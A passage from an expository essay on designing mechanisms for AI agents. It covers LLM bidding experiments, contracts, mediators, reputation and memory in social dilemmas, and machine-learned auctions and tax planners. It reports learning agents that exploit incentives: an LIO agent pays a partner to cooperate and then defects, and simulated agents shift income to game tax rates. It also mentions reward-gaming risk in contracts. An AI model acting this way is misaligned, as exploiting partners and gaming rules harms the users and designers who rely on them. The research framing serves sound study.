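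Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones were already close to truthful. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in the private-value auctions with usable data. The three large models without such reasoning strayed further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. In a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay, language-model bidders placed 63 per cent of decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but 7 per cent when late bids extended it. Simple bidding errors will probably matter less as models improve, but these experiments do not test package auctions, where bidding is harder and bidders can profit by using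 false names.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

In the auction experiments, the researchers told each model what the item was worth to it. An agent that bids on its own judgement has to supply that value itself, and VCG assumes that it has a value to report. To have one, the agent needs preferences that do not change with the wording of a question or the order of the options.

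The evidence that language models have consistent preferences is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios. Most models nearly always expressed a preference, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for the OpenAI models. But all the open-weight models except Gemma 4 tended to favour whichever option came first. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not affect the choice between the other two.

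*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter condition to test whether a model has one stable ranking that it applies with random error. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All the models violated this condition on every dataset, by more than any single ranking with independent random error could explain. The data included moral dilemmas, where a stable ranking may be harder to form than among portfolios. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

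The problem is smaller when a user supplies the values, or when an agent can calculate them from something measurable, such as the cost of finishing a job an hour late. When a model has to judge the values itself, an opponent may be able to lower the model's bid by changing the order or wording of the options it sees. VCG does not protect against this, because the agent honestly reports the value it has at that moment.

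## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation in social dilemmas

An auction replaces the agents' original interaction with a procedure that a designer controls, but often nobody has that much control. When agents from two companies share a database, for example, neither company can redesign the whole situation, but they may be able to add something to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four additions that can make cooperation in a social dilemma serve each agent's own interest: repeating the game, signing contracts, delegating to a mediator, and showing agents how their partners behaved in the past. The agents keep all their original actions, and no outsider has to supply or take away any payoff. These additions can work even when the agents are entirely selfish, so they don't require every developer to train its agents to be kind.

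Promises alone don't secure cooperation between A and B in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is still each player's dominant strategy when they choose.

### Repetition

Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both use a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, so it can expect a total of

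2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

For repetition to sustain cooperation, the agents must not know which round is the last. If they knew it was round 100, both would defect in that round because nobody could punish them afterwards. Nothing they did in round 99 could then change what happened in round 100, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

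Grim triggers are easy to analyse but fragile, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each agent defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair has about a 37 per cent chance of still cooperating after 50 rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a defector can regain the partner's cooperation by cooperating again. It did particularly well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

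### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 against a cooperator, where defecting earns 1.5, and 1.5 against a defector, where defecting earns 1, so cooperating is dominant. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both agents have a reason to sign because they can expect 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

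Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use this contract to introduce a general result. One agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone can observe the state of the game. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent's policy remains a best response from any point the game could reach, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

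The agents may share that total very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can add a signing fee of 1 to its offer. B then gets 1, the same as without the contract, and A gets 3. Letting several agents make offers, which might seem fairer, breaks the guarantee, because an agent can use its own contract to strengthen its position for when another agent makes an offer. A designer who wants a fair division can limit the payments, but this may reduce the total.

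The guarantee also depends on consent. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) study players who make binding promises to pay one another depending on what everyone does, without the recipient's agreement. Such promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and promising costs nothing.

If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3.5 instead of 3, no fixed pair of promises is stable. A can promise B slightly more than 1 for cooperating while A defects. B then does better by cooperating, and A keeps almost 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. If B has made promises of its own, A can cancel them by promising to hand back whatever it receives. Each agent can therefore secure almost 2.5, but they have at most 4 to share, so at least one can always gain by changing its promises. Tewolde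 and colleagues interpret Jackson and Wilkie's result as ruling out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma through one-sided promises, but this depends on the payoffs. With the original payoff of 3, A would keep just under 2 after paying B, so it would have no reason to make the promise.

Later work requires agents to accept a contract before it takes effect, or lets them build up commitments gradually. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, compare this gradual approach to disarmament. A side that gives up too much at once becomes vulnerable, but earlier work by Deng and Conitzer showed that the sides can disarm through a series of small steps.

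### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Groups of two, four and eight agents played five games. In one, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. Selfish agents that train separately all go after the apples and leave the river dirty. Under a contract, the others give an agent some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes.

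Contracts can do something the other additions can't, which is let one agent compensate another. In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind a group of cars on the way to a merge. The ambulance loses 100 for each moment of delay and a car loses only 1, so the total payoff is highest if the cars let the ambulance through. But the cars lose by giving way unless the ambulance compensates them, however well they all coordinate.

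In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at all three group sizes. In Cleanup and in Harvest, a game about overusing a stock of apples, ordinary training often fell short when there were more agents. This was probably because the agents had not learned how to respond to each contract early in training, so the proposer could not tell which contracts were good. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, and then, with that behaviour fixed, learned which contracts to propose and accept.

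With this method, the agents in the three more complex games nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run them all. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and selfish training did best. But a joint controller becomes much harder to train as the number of agents grows, so matching it does not prove that the agents reached the best possible result. The researchers also designed the contracts by hand, so the agents chose only the size of the payment. In Cleanup, an agent could offer between 0 and 0.2 per piece of waste, but it did not have to work out that cleaning was what to pay for.

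### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its choice. It announces in advance what it will do in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
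| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is weakly dominant for A because it is never worse than cooperating or defecting on its own, and it is better than defecting if B delegates. The mediator needs no payments or future rounds because it lets each agent make its cooperation conditional on the other's. Agents that can read each other's code could do this without a mediator.

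### Reputation

Repetition sustains cooperation between agents that keep meeting. If partners change every round, agent A may never get the chance to punish agent B for defecting, but B's later partners can punish B if they know what it did.

A first-order record shows only how an agent acted in earlier rounds. If B's record contains a defection, B may have exploited a cooperator, or it may have punished an agent that had exploited others. If other agents punish B in both cases, agents have a reason not to punish defectors, because doing so exposes them to punishment. A higher-order record also shows how B's earlier partners had behaved before they met B, so other agents can tell exploitation from punishment.

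One strategy that uses higher-order records initially labels every agent good. An agent that defects against a good partner becomes bad permanently. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a good partner gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation again holds if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

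### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues bring these arguments together in one theorem. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that gives every agent more, a mediator or contracts allow agents to obtain the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition or higher-order records also make this possible if another round is likely enough. With first-order records, they prove the result only for an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

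The proof has the same structure in each case. All agents play their part in the better outcome, and any departure sends them back to the original equilibrium:

- Under repetition, the agents use a grim trigger. If they are likely enough to meet again, the future losses outweigh anything an agent could gain by deviating once.
- With reputation, agents use the labels described above, so that new partners carry out the punishment.
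- With a mediator, every agent proposes a mediator that plays the better outcome if all delegate and the original equilibrium otherwise. The agents approve and delegate to this mediator only.
- With contracts, every agent that plays its part collects a payment from each of the others. The payment is larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating, so playing one's part is dominant once all have signed. If everyone complies, the payments cancel out.

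The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee that agents will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four additions. If B defects in every round whatever happens, A can do no better than defect too. If B refuses to use the mediator and defects, A gets 1 whether or not it delegates. If B will not sign a contract, A's signature has no effect. The result Christoffersen and colleagues prove for a single proposer is stronger because it excludes bad equilibria.

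### Six language models in four dilemmas

To see which equilibrium language models reach in practice, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. The others were:

- a public goods game, in which three agents each decide whether to put one unit into a pool, which then grows by half and pays out equally to all three;
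- the traveler's dilemma, in which two agents each name a number from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the agent that named it and minus 2 for the other, so that each gains by slightly undercutting the other;
- a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and hid the familiar names of the games and actions. They ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and the agents could see the last three rounds. In theory, this is enough to support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a three-round punishment would make a defector lose about 1.95 points on average, compared with a gain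 of 1 point from defecting.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it, while each agent chose individually whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

Average payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The last column gives the average after a simulated period of selection.

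| Addition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| First-order reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
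| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any added mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Earlier studies had found free-riding mainly in reasoning models, but here the newer models without reasoning defected too. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it mostly kept its unit.

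Contracts did best on average, largely because they worked much better than the alternatives in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation were about equal, and repetition was not far behind. The overall averages have wide margins of error (±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediation), so the order of those two is uncertain.

The selection test simulates a society in which users switch to whichever models earn more. Every model starts with an equal share of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it (replicator dynamics). When no mechanism was added, selection removed the more cooperative models and drove payoffs close to the minimum. Repetition, mediation and contracts each reversed this effect, because models that cooperated earned more than those that did not. There is no figure for reputation because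 partners change every round under that mechanism, so there are no fixed match-ups from which to calculate which model would spread.

This is encouraging for those who worry that competition will erode cooperation. But the simulation only changed how common each model was, and the models did not learn during selection. The outcome may also depend on the starting mix. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, so a population of almost all unconditional defectors could stay that way.

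### Why reputation did badly

Reputation systems failed partly because many agents acquired records of defection at the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time. In later rounds, agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had recently defected. A few early defections could therefore spread through the whole group.

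The models also failed to reward good behaviour, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the agents gave for their choices. Under the reputation mechanism, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions, and none appealed to reciprocity.

The models seem to have cooperated less when they had more information. Higher-order records, which are better in theory, produced less cooperation than first-order ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models generally cooperated less when they could see three past rounds instead of two. With first-order records, average payoffs in the same game fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, although expecting more rounds should make cooperation more attractive. The samples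 are small, but the results suggest that the models were not following the strategies that make reputation work.

The models could use records when there was less temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, cooperating is an agent's best response to a cooperator, but defecting is safer if the partner might defect. Average payoffs rose from 3.67 with no mechanism added to 4.96 with first-order records and 4.89 with higher-order ones, close to the 5 that each agent gets from mutual cooperation. Reputation may therefore help more when agents only doubt each other's cooperation than when they can gain by exploiting each other.

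### How good the proposals were

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games. Cooperation was weakly dominant under 94 per cent of the proposed contracts for the public goods game and 81 per cent of those for the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two roles differ. Claude's contracts succeeded there 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

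A group often needed only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Agents signed the winning contracts at even higher rates. Mediation did worse than contracts on average, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was sound. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was dominant but still randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had removed such models, mediation did as well as contracts.

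Some agents can lose even when the group's total payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged a payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that universal cooperation pays. Claude's payoff varied greatly between runs, so a few large payments may explain its low average. Even so, an agent that signs contracts readily can end up paying for everyone else's cooperation.

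### When longer memory hurts

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often cooperate less when they remember more, even though punishing defectors requires memory. Seven open-weight language models played copies of themselves in versions of the same four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another, and the study varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80.

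With no history, most models cooperated little. Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but Liu and colleagues report that it declined as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The size of the decline varied widely. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51 per cent of the time with two rounds of history and 10 per cent with 80, while Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 38 to 35 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly at every history length from 1 to 80, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92 to 21 per cent.

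Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers kept 80 rounds of history in the trust game but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. The length of the prompt was therefore not the main cause of the drop in cooperation. Old defections seem to have kept the agents from trusting again. In mixed pairs, the long-memory agent also cooperated less than its short-memory partner, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

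Reasoning often made the problem worse, as agents used it to list past defections. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision and in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose the game with the largest gap for each model, so these figures do not represent the typical effect.

The models that kept cooperating also wrote more about long-term benefits in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning caused the cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of it from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, training raised the model's cooperation from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not part of the training. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also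 played only copies of itself, so the result does not show whether a partner that defects could exploit it.

Designers may get better results by giving agents a limited or summarised history instead of a complete one. The history should keep enough of the past for an agent to notice exploitation, while letting old mistakes fade. However, a patient opponent can exploit an agent once and wait until the record disappears.

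### Enforcement and authorship

All these experiments assume perfect enforcement. Christoffersen and colleagues built the contract into the agents' rewards, so an agent could not break it. Outside a simulation, someone has to hold the money or be able to collect it, and a court may be too slow for agents that make thousands of deals an hour. Having a trusted third party hold payment in advance would help, but this ties up funds and covers losses only up to the amount held. A mediator must also be trusted to follow its published plan, and it must be able to stop an agent that has delegated to it from also acting on its own.

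Repetition can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer, but agents must be likely to meet again and must recognise one another when they do. Reputation depends even more on stable identities. An agent that can easily create a new account can leave its bad record behind, just as a bidder can use false names in an auction. This would be especially advantageous because the models are generous towards partners with no history.

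Contracts also require something that agents can transfer. Money works if the agents' users care about money and have authorised them to spend it. Even if the Rust agent in Anthropic's turf war had offered to pay, the Go agent would have had no authority to give up its user's project in return. A mediator would not have needed payments, but somebody would still have had to decide what was fair to three users who wanted different things.

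The agents, or whoever enforces the rules, also have to see what happened. In the experiments, every defection was visible and unambiguous. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can rely on the state of the game alone if each agent's deviation leaves a distinct trace, but many real failures leave no such trace. When a shared server slows down, the operator may not be able to tell which agent overused it, or whether any did. Punishing the wrong agent can then start the retaliation that the rules were supposed to prevent.

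A contract is easy to write when there are two possible actions and the prompt lists every payoff, but in a real task, whoever writes the contract has to define good behaviour in terms that agents cannot exploit. An agent paid for each piece of waste it removes from a river benefits from more waste, and outside a simulated game it might be able to add some. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the contract as the metric. A contract that is good for the agents also may not benefit anyone else, since competing sellers can use the same payments and punishments to keep prices high.

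The experiments with language models leave these problems largely untested. Three runs per match-up are enough to compare averages over many games but not to judge a particular pair of models, and newer models have since replaced most of those in CoopEval. These may write better contracts and delegate more reliably, as the stronger models in the experiment did. They may also be better at finding terms that favour themselves, but a game with two actions and simple payments gives them little chance to do so.

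## Mechanisms found by machine learning

Economists derived the VCG payment mathematically, and the language models in CoopEval wrote their contracts by reasoning from a short table of payoffs. Many situations are too complicated for either approach. A designer who can simulate the situation can instead try some rules, let simulated agents learn to do well under them, measure the results and adjust the rules. This is a form of automated mechanism design, which uses computers to search for rules rather than deriving them.

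### A planner above the agents

The program that sets the rules is usually called a planner, and its problem has two levels:

maximise W(*r*, π₁, …, πₙ) over the rules *r*

subject to: each πᵢ maximises agent *i*'s own payoff under *r*, given the other agents' policies

W is a measure of welfare, such as the agents' total payoff, and πᵢ is agent *i*'s policy. The planner controls only *r*. The agents' own learning determines the policies, so the planner has to find rules under which selfish learning leads somewhere good. The basic algorithm repeats four steps:

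1. The planner sets the rules, such as a tax schedule, a payment for cooperating or a way of allocating goods.
2. The agents act under these rules many times, and each adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff.
3. The planner measures welfare under the new behaviour.
4. The planner changes the rules in the direction that seems to raise welfare, and the cycle starts again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the planner can fine defectors but doesn't know the payoffs. With a fine of 0.5, the agents learn to defect and earn a total of 2 before fines. With a fine of 1.5, they learn to cooperate and earn a total of 4. By trying both, the planner can discover that the higher fine works.

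The search is difficult partly because every change to the rules changes what the agents are trying to learn. If the planner measures welfare too soon after a change, the result reflects behaviour the agents learned under the old rules. Waiting until they have finished learning may still give the planner no guidance, because both agents continue to defect when the fine rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

### Auctions that penalise the gain from lying

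Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how to auction a single item for the highest expected revenue, but nobody has found the general answer for even two items and two bidders. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to search for one. Their system, RegretNet, takes the bids as input and gives each bidder's chance of winning each item and its payment as output. The network can never charge a bidder more than the value it reported for what it expects to receive, but nothing in the network's structure makes honesty the best choice. Training has to achieve that by reducing a quantity called regret:

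regret of bidder *i* = (payoff from its most profitable bid) − (payoff from its honest bid)

with the other bids held fixed. In a first-price auction where an agent values a slot at 8 and its only rival bids 3, an honest bid gains nothing and a bid just above 3 gains almost 5, so regret is almost 5. An auction in which regret is always zero is strategy-proof.

The inner level here is a search for the best lie. For each set of values in the training data, a program starts from a false bid and improves it in 25 small steps. The network then adjusts to increase

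revenue − Σ λᵢ × regretᵢ − (ρ/2) × (Σ regretᵢ)²

where the weights λᵢ keep growing as long as regret remains. With two bidders, two items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learned auction earned 0.878 on average, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier design, and measured regret was below 0.001. The method also handled five bidders and ten items, far beyond what theorists had solved.

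In a simpler case where the maximum revenue for a strategy-proof auction is known to be 0.550, the learned auction earned slightly more, 0.554. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remained, so part of the revenue depended on bidders passing up gains from misreporting their values.

An estimate of regret is also only as reliable as the search that produces it. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested RegretNet and some of its successors on a sale of ten items to three bidders. RegretFormer, a later model, had a regret of about 0.005 by its own test, which starts from one random lie. Under another model's test settings, with 300 starting points and smaller steps, its regret was 0.144, or 28 times as high. RegretNet's own estimate was much more reliable, since its test was thorough and neither of the other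 two tests found more regret. But thorough tests are slow. For ALGnet, another successor, a three-hour test with five bidders found a regret of 0.00015, while a 217-hour search found 0.0052.

A bidder that can query the auction program could run the stronger search itself. The reported regret is also an average, so a value of 0.001 could come from a gain of 1 in one case out of a thousand. A strategic agent would look for that case.

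Strategy-proofness can sometimes be checked exactly. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that all the RegretNet auctions it used for comparison passed a test for complete strategy-proofness. Exact verification of one set of ten auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes. An operator that expects capable bidders should want such a proof, but You et al. show that the computation needed to find regret exactly grows exponentially with the number of items.

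### Paying learners to cooperate

In a social dilemma, a planner can add rewards and fines to the game itself. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, avoided the wait for agents to finish learning by having their planner predict each agent's next learning step. The planner changes its payments in proportion to

Σ (effect of the payments on agent *i*'s next step) × (effect of that step on total welfare)

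In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent that switches to cooperation adds 1 to the joint payoff. Raising the fine from 0.2 to 0.4 slows the agents' drift towards defection. Both factors are therefore positive, and the planner keeps raising the fine even though neither agent has started to cooperate.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on pairs of learners whose policies were a single number, the probability of cooperating. Their prisoner's dilemma gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0. They also used a stag hunt and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, in per cent, after 4,000 rounds without the planner, after 4,000 rounds with it, and after 4,000 more rounds once the planner had stopped.

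| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004 | 98.7 | 0.48 |
| Chicken | 3.7 | 99.0 | 53.8 |
| Stag hunt | 0.004 | 99.1 | 99.6 |

Cooperation lasted without the planner in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium there, so the agents only needed help to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once defection was rare, and its payments fell towards zero.

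The planner in these runs could calculate exactly how its payments affected the agents. When it had to estimate this from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Even then, it had access to the agents' internal parameters, which rival companies would have good reason to hide.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses no central planner. Its agents, called LIO agents, each have one network for choosing actions and another for rewarding other agents. After an episode, the recipients update their policies using all their rewards, including those from other agents. The agents then play again, and each giver adjusts the rewards it gives according to how the recipients' new behaviour affected its own payoff, minus a penalty for giving. Each agent therefore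 acts as a planner for the others, but maximises its own payoff instead of total welfare. Unlike the contracts in CoopEval, these rewards don't require anyone's consent.

In the Escape Room game, one agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Two ordinary reinforcement learners ended up with negative payoffs. Letting them send each other rewards as an extra action helped only sometimes, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Pairs of LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In a simplified version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and sent it rewards.

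The Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because *D3C* (2020), which presents a rival method, found that a standard learning algorithm without gifts also did well in that version of the game. *D3C* also objects that LIO is hard to scale because each agent needs to know every other agent's policies and returns. Yang and colleagues tested a version that estimates the other agents' policies from their behaviour, but it solved the Escape Room more slowly.

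A more serious problem appeared when Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The ordinary learner could not reward cooperation in return, so the LIO agent had no reason to cooperate. As with the one-sided promises that Jackson and Wilkie studied, the agent offering the incentive can keep nearly all of the gain. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

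### Tax schedules in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) applied two-level learning to a richer setting. Their agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and earn coins by building houses. Some agents earn more per house than others. The simulation lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket. The revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares.

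Zheng and colleagues staggered the training to keep the two levels, agents and planner, from destabilising each other. The agents first learned to work with little or no labour cost or tax. They then faced highly random tax rates, so that they would know how to respond to almost any schedule before the planner began to optimise. Christoffersen and colleagues later used a similar order, first training agents under random contracts.

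The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and from how strongly income responds to taxation. In a one-step economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same schedule. In the full simulation with four agents, the planner beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent on average utility weighted towards low earners, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

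The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect the others. In the simulation, a higher rate on top incomes led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the agents selling them. The planner could learn about this effect from experience. But a result from economies of four and ten agents is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a large economy, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies.

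High-earning agents also learned to game the taxes by moving income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. This works when the rate falls as income rises, as it did in parts of the learned schedule. For example, suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins each year and 10 per cent on the rest. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. Under a progressive tax, uneven earnings are taxed more, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes.

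The learned schedule still produced the highest welfare because the planner had trained against agents that gamed it. That protection covers only the tricks the simulated agents found. If the planner stops learning once its rules are in force, agents that keep learning may find others.

### Rules that people vote for

A planner that trains on simulated agents may also misjudge real ones. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this with people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each round, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three each received between 2 and 10. Under an equal split, each contributed coin returned only 0.4 coins to its contributor, so players had a reason to keep their coins.

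The researchers trained neural networks on data from human games to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained the planner to find a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival one, then voted for the one they preferred. Each group played again under one of the two rules, chosen with probability equal to its share of the four votes, so players had no reason to vote strategically. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players.

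The learned rule beat all three standard alternatives overall. It won 66.2 per cent of votes against an equal split and 60.8 per cent against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with the growth. It won 54.5 per cent against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, though there was no reliable difference when starting wealth was most unequal. The learned rule's payments also depended on the fraction contributed, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half. It won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

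Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When 736 people compared the two planners' rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human data. The second planner's rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players when wealth was unequal, so the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. With equal starting wealth, people showed no clear preference.

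Rules for AI agents could fail in the same way. GPT-4o cooperated more readily than the newer models in CoopEval, so a planner that tuned its payments to GPT-4o would probably set them too low for later models.

### Language models as planners and citizens

Most automated mechanism design assumes that agents have explicit payoffs and a fixed list of actions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that networks of language-model agents need rules for open-ended tasks, and that these rules are often written as text. A language model can draft such rules, and other language models can simulate the agents subject to them.

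*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the small model Llama-3.1-8B for both the workers and the planner. A hundred workers, with skills and personas based on US census data, chose how many hours to work, while the planner adjusted the tax brackets. Neither side's network changed during the simulation. The agents learned from the results of earlier choices, which were included in their prompts. The planner's prompt also included the best tax schedule so far. Removing the instruction to settle on tax schedules that had worked cut welfare from 84.9 to 63.0 per cent of the estimated optimum.

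The planner's schedule raised measured welfare by 93 per cent over the US federal schedule. The federal schedule is a weak baseline, since nobody designed it for this simulation or this measure. In the detailed results, the Saez schedules did better than the planner's, with a gain of 114 per cent over the federal schedule in the same test, although the paper's abstract claims that the planner improved on Saez taxes. However, the researchers found those Saez schedules by starting from the planner's own solution and improving it. The experiment therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a small language model can find a good starting point for a conventional search.

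In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. They make their own laws by discussing proposals, writing them as short Python programs and voting, and the laws that pass stay in force in later rounds. Self-government raised the rate at which whole communities survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity.

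### Who chooses the objective

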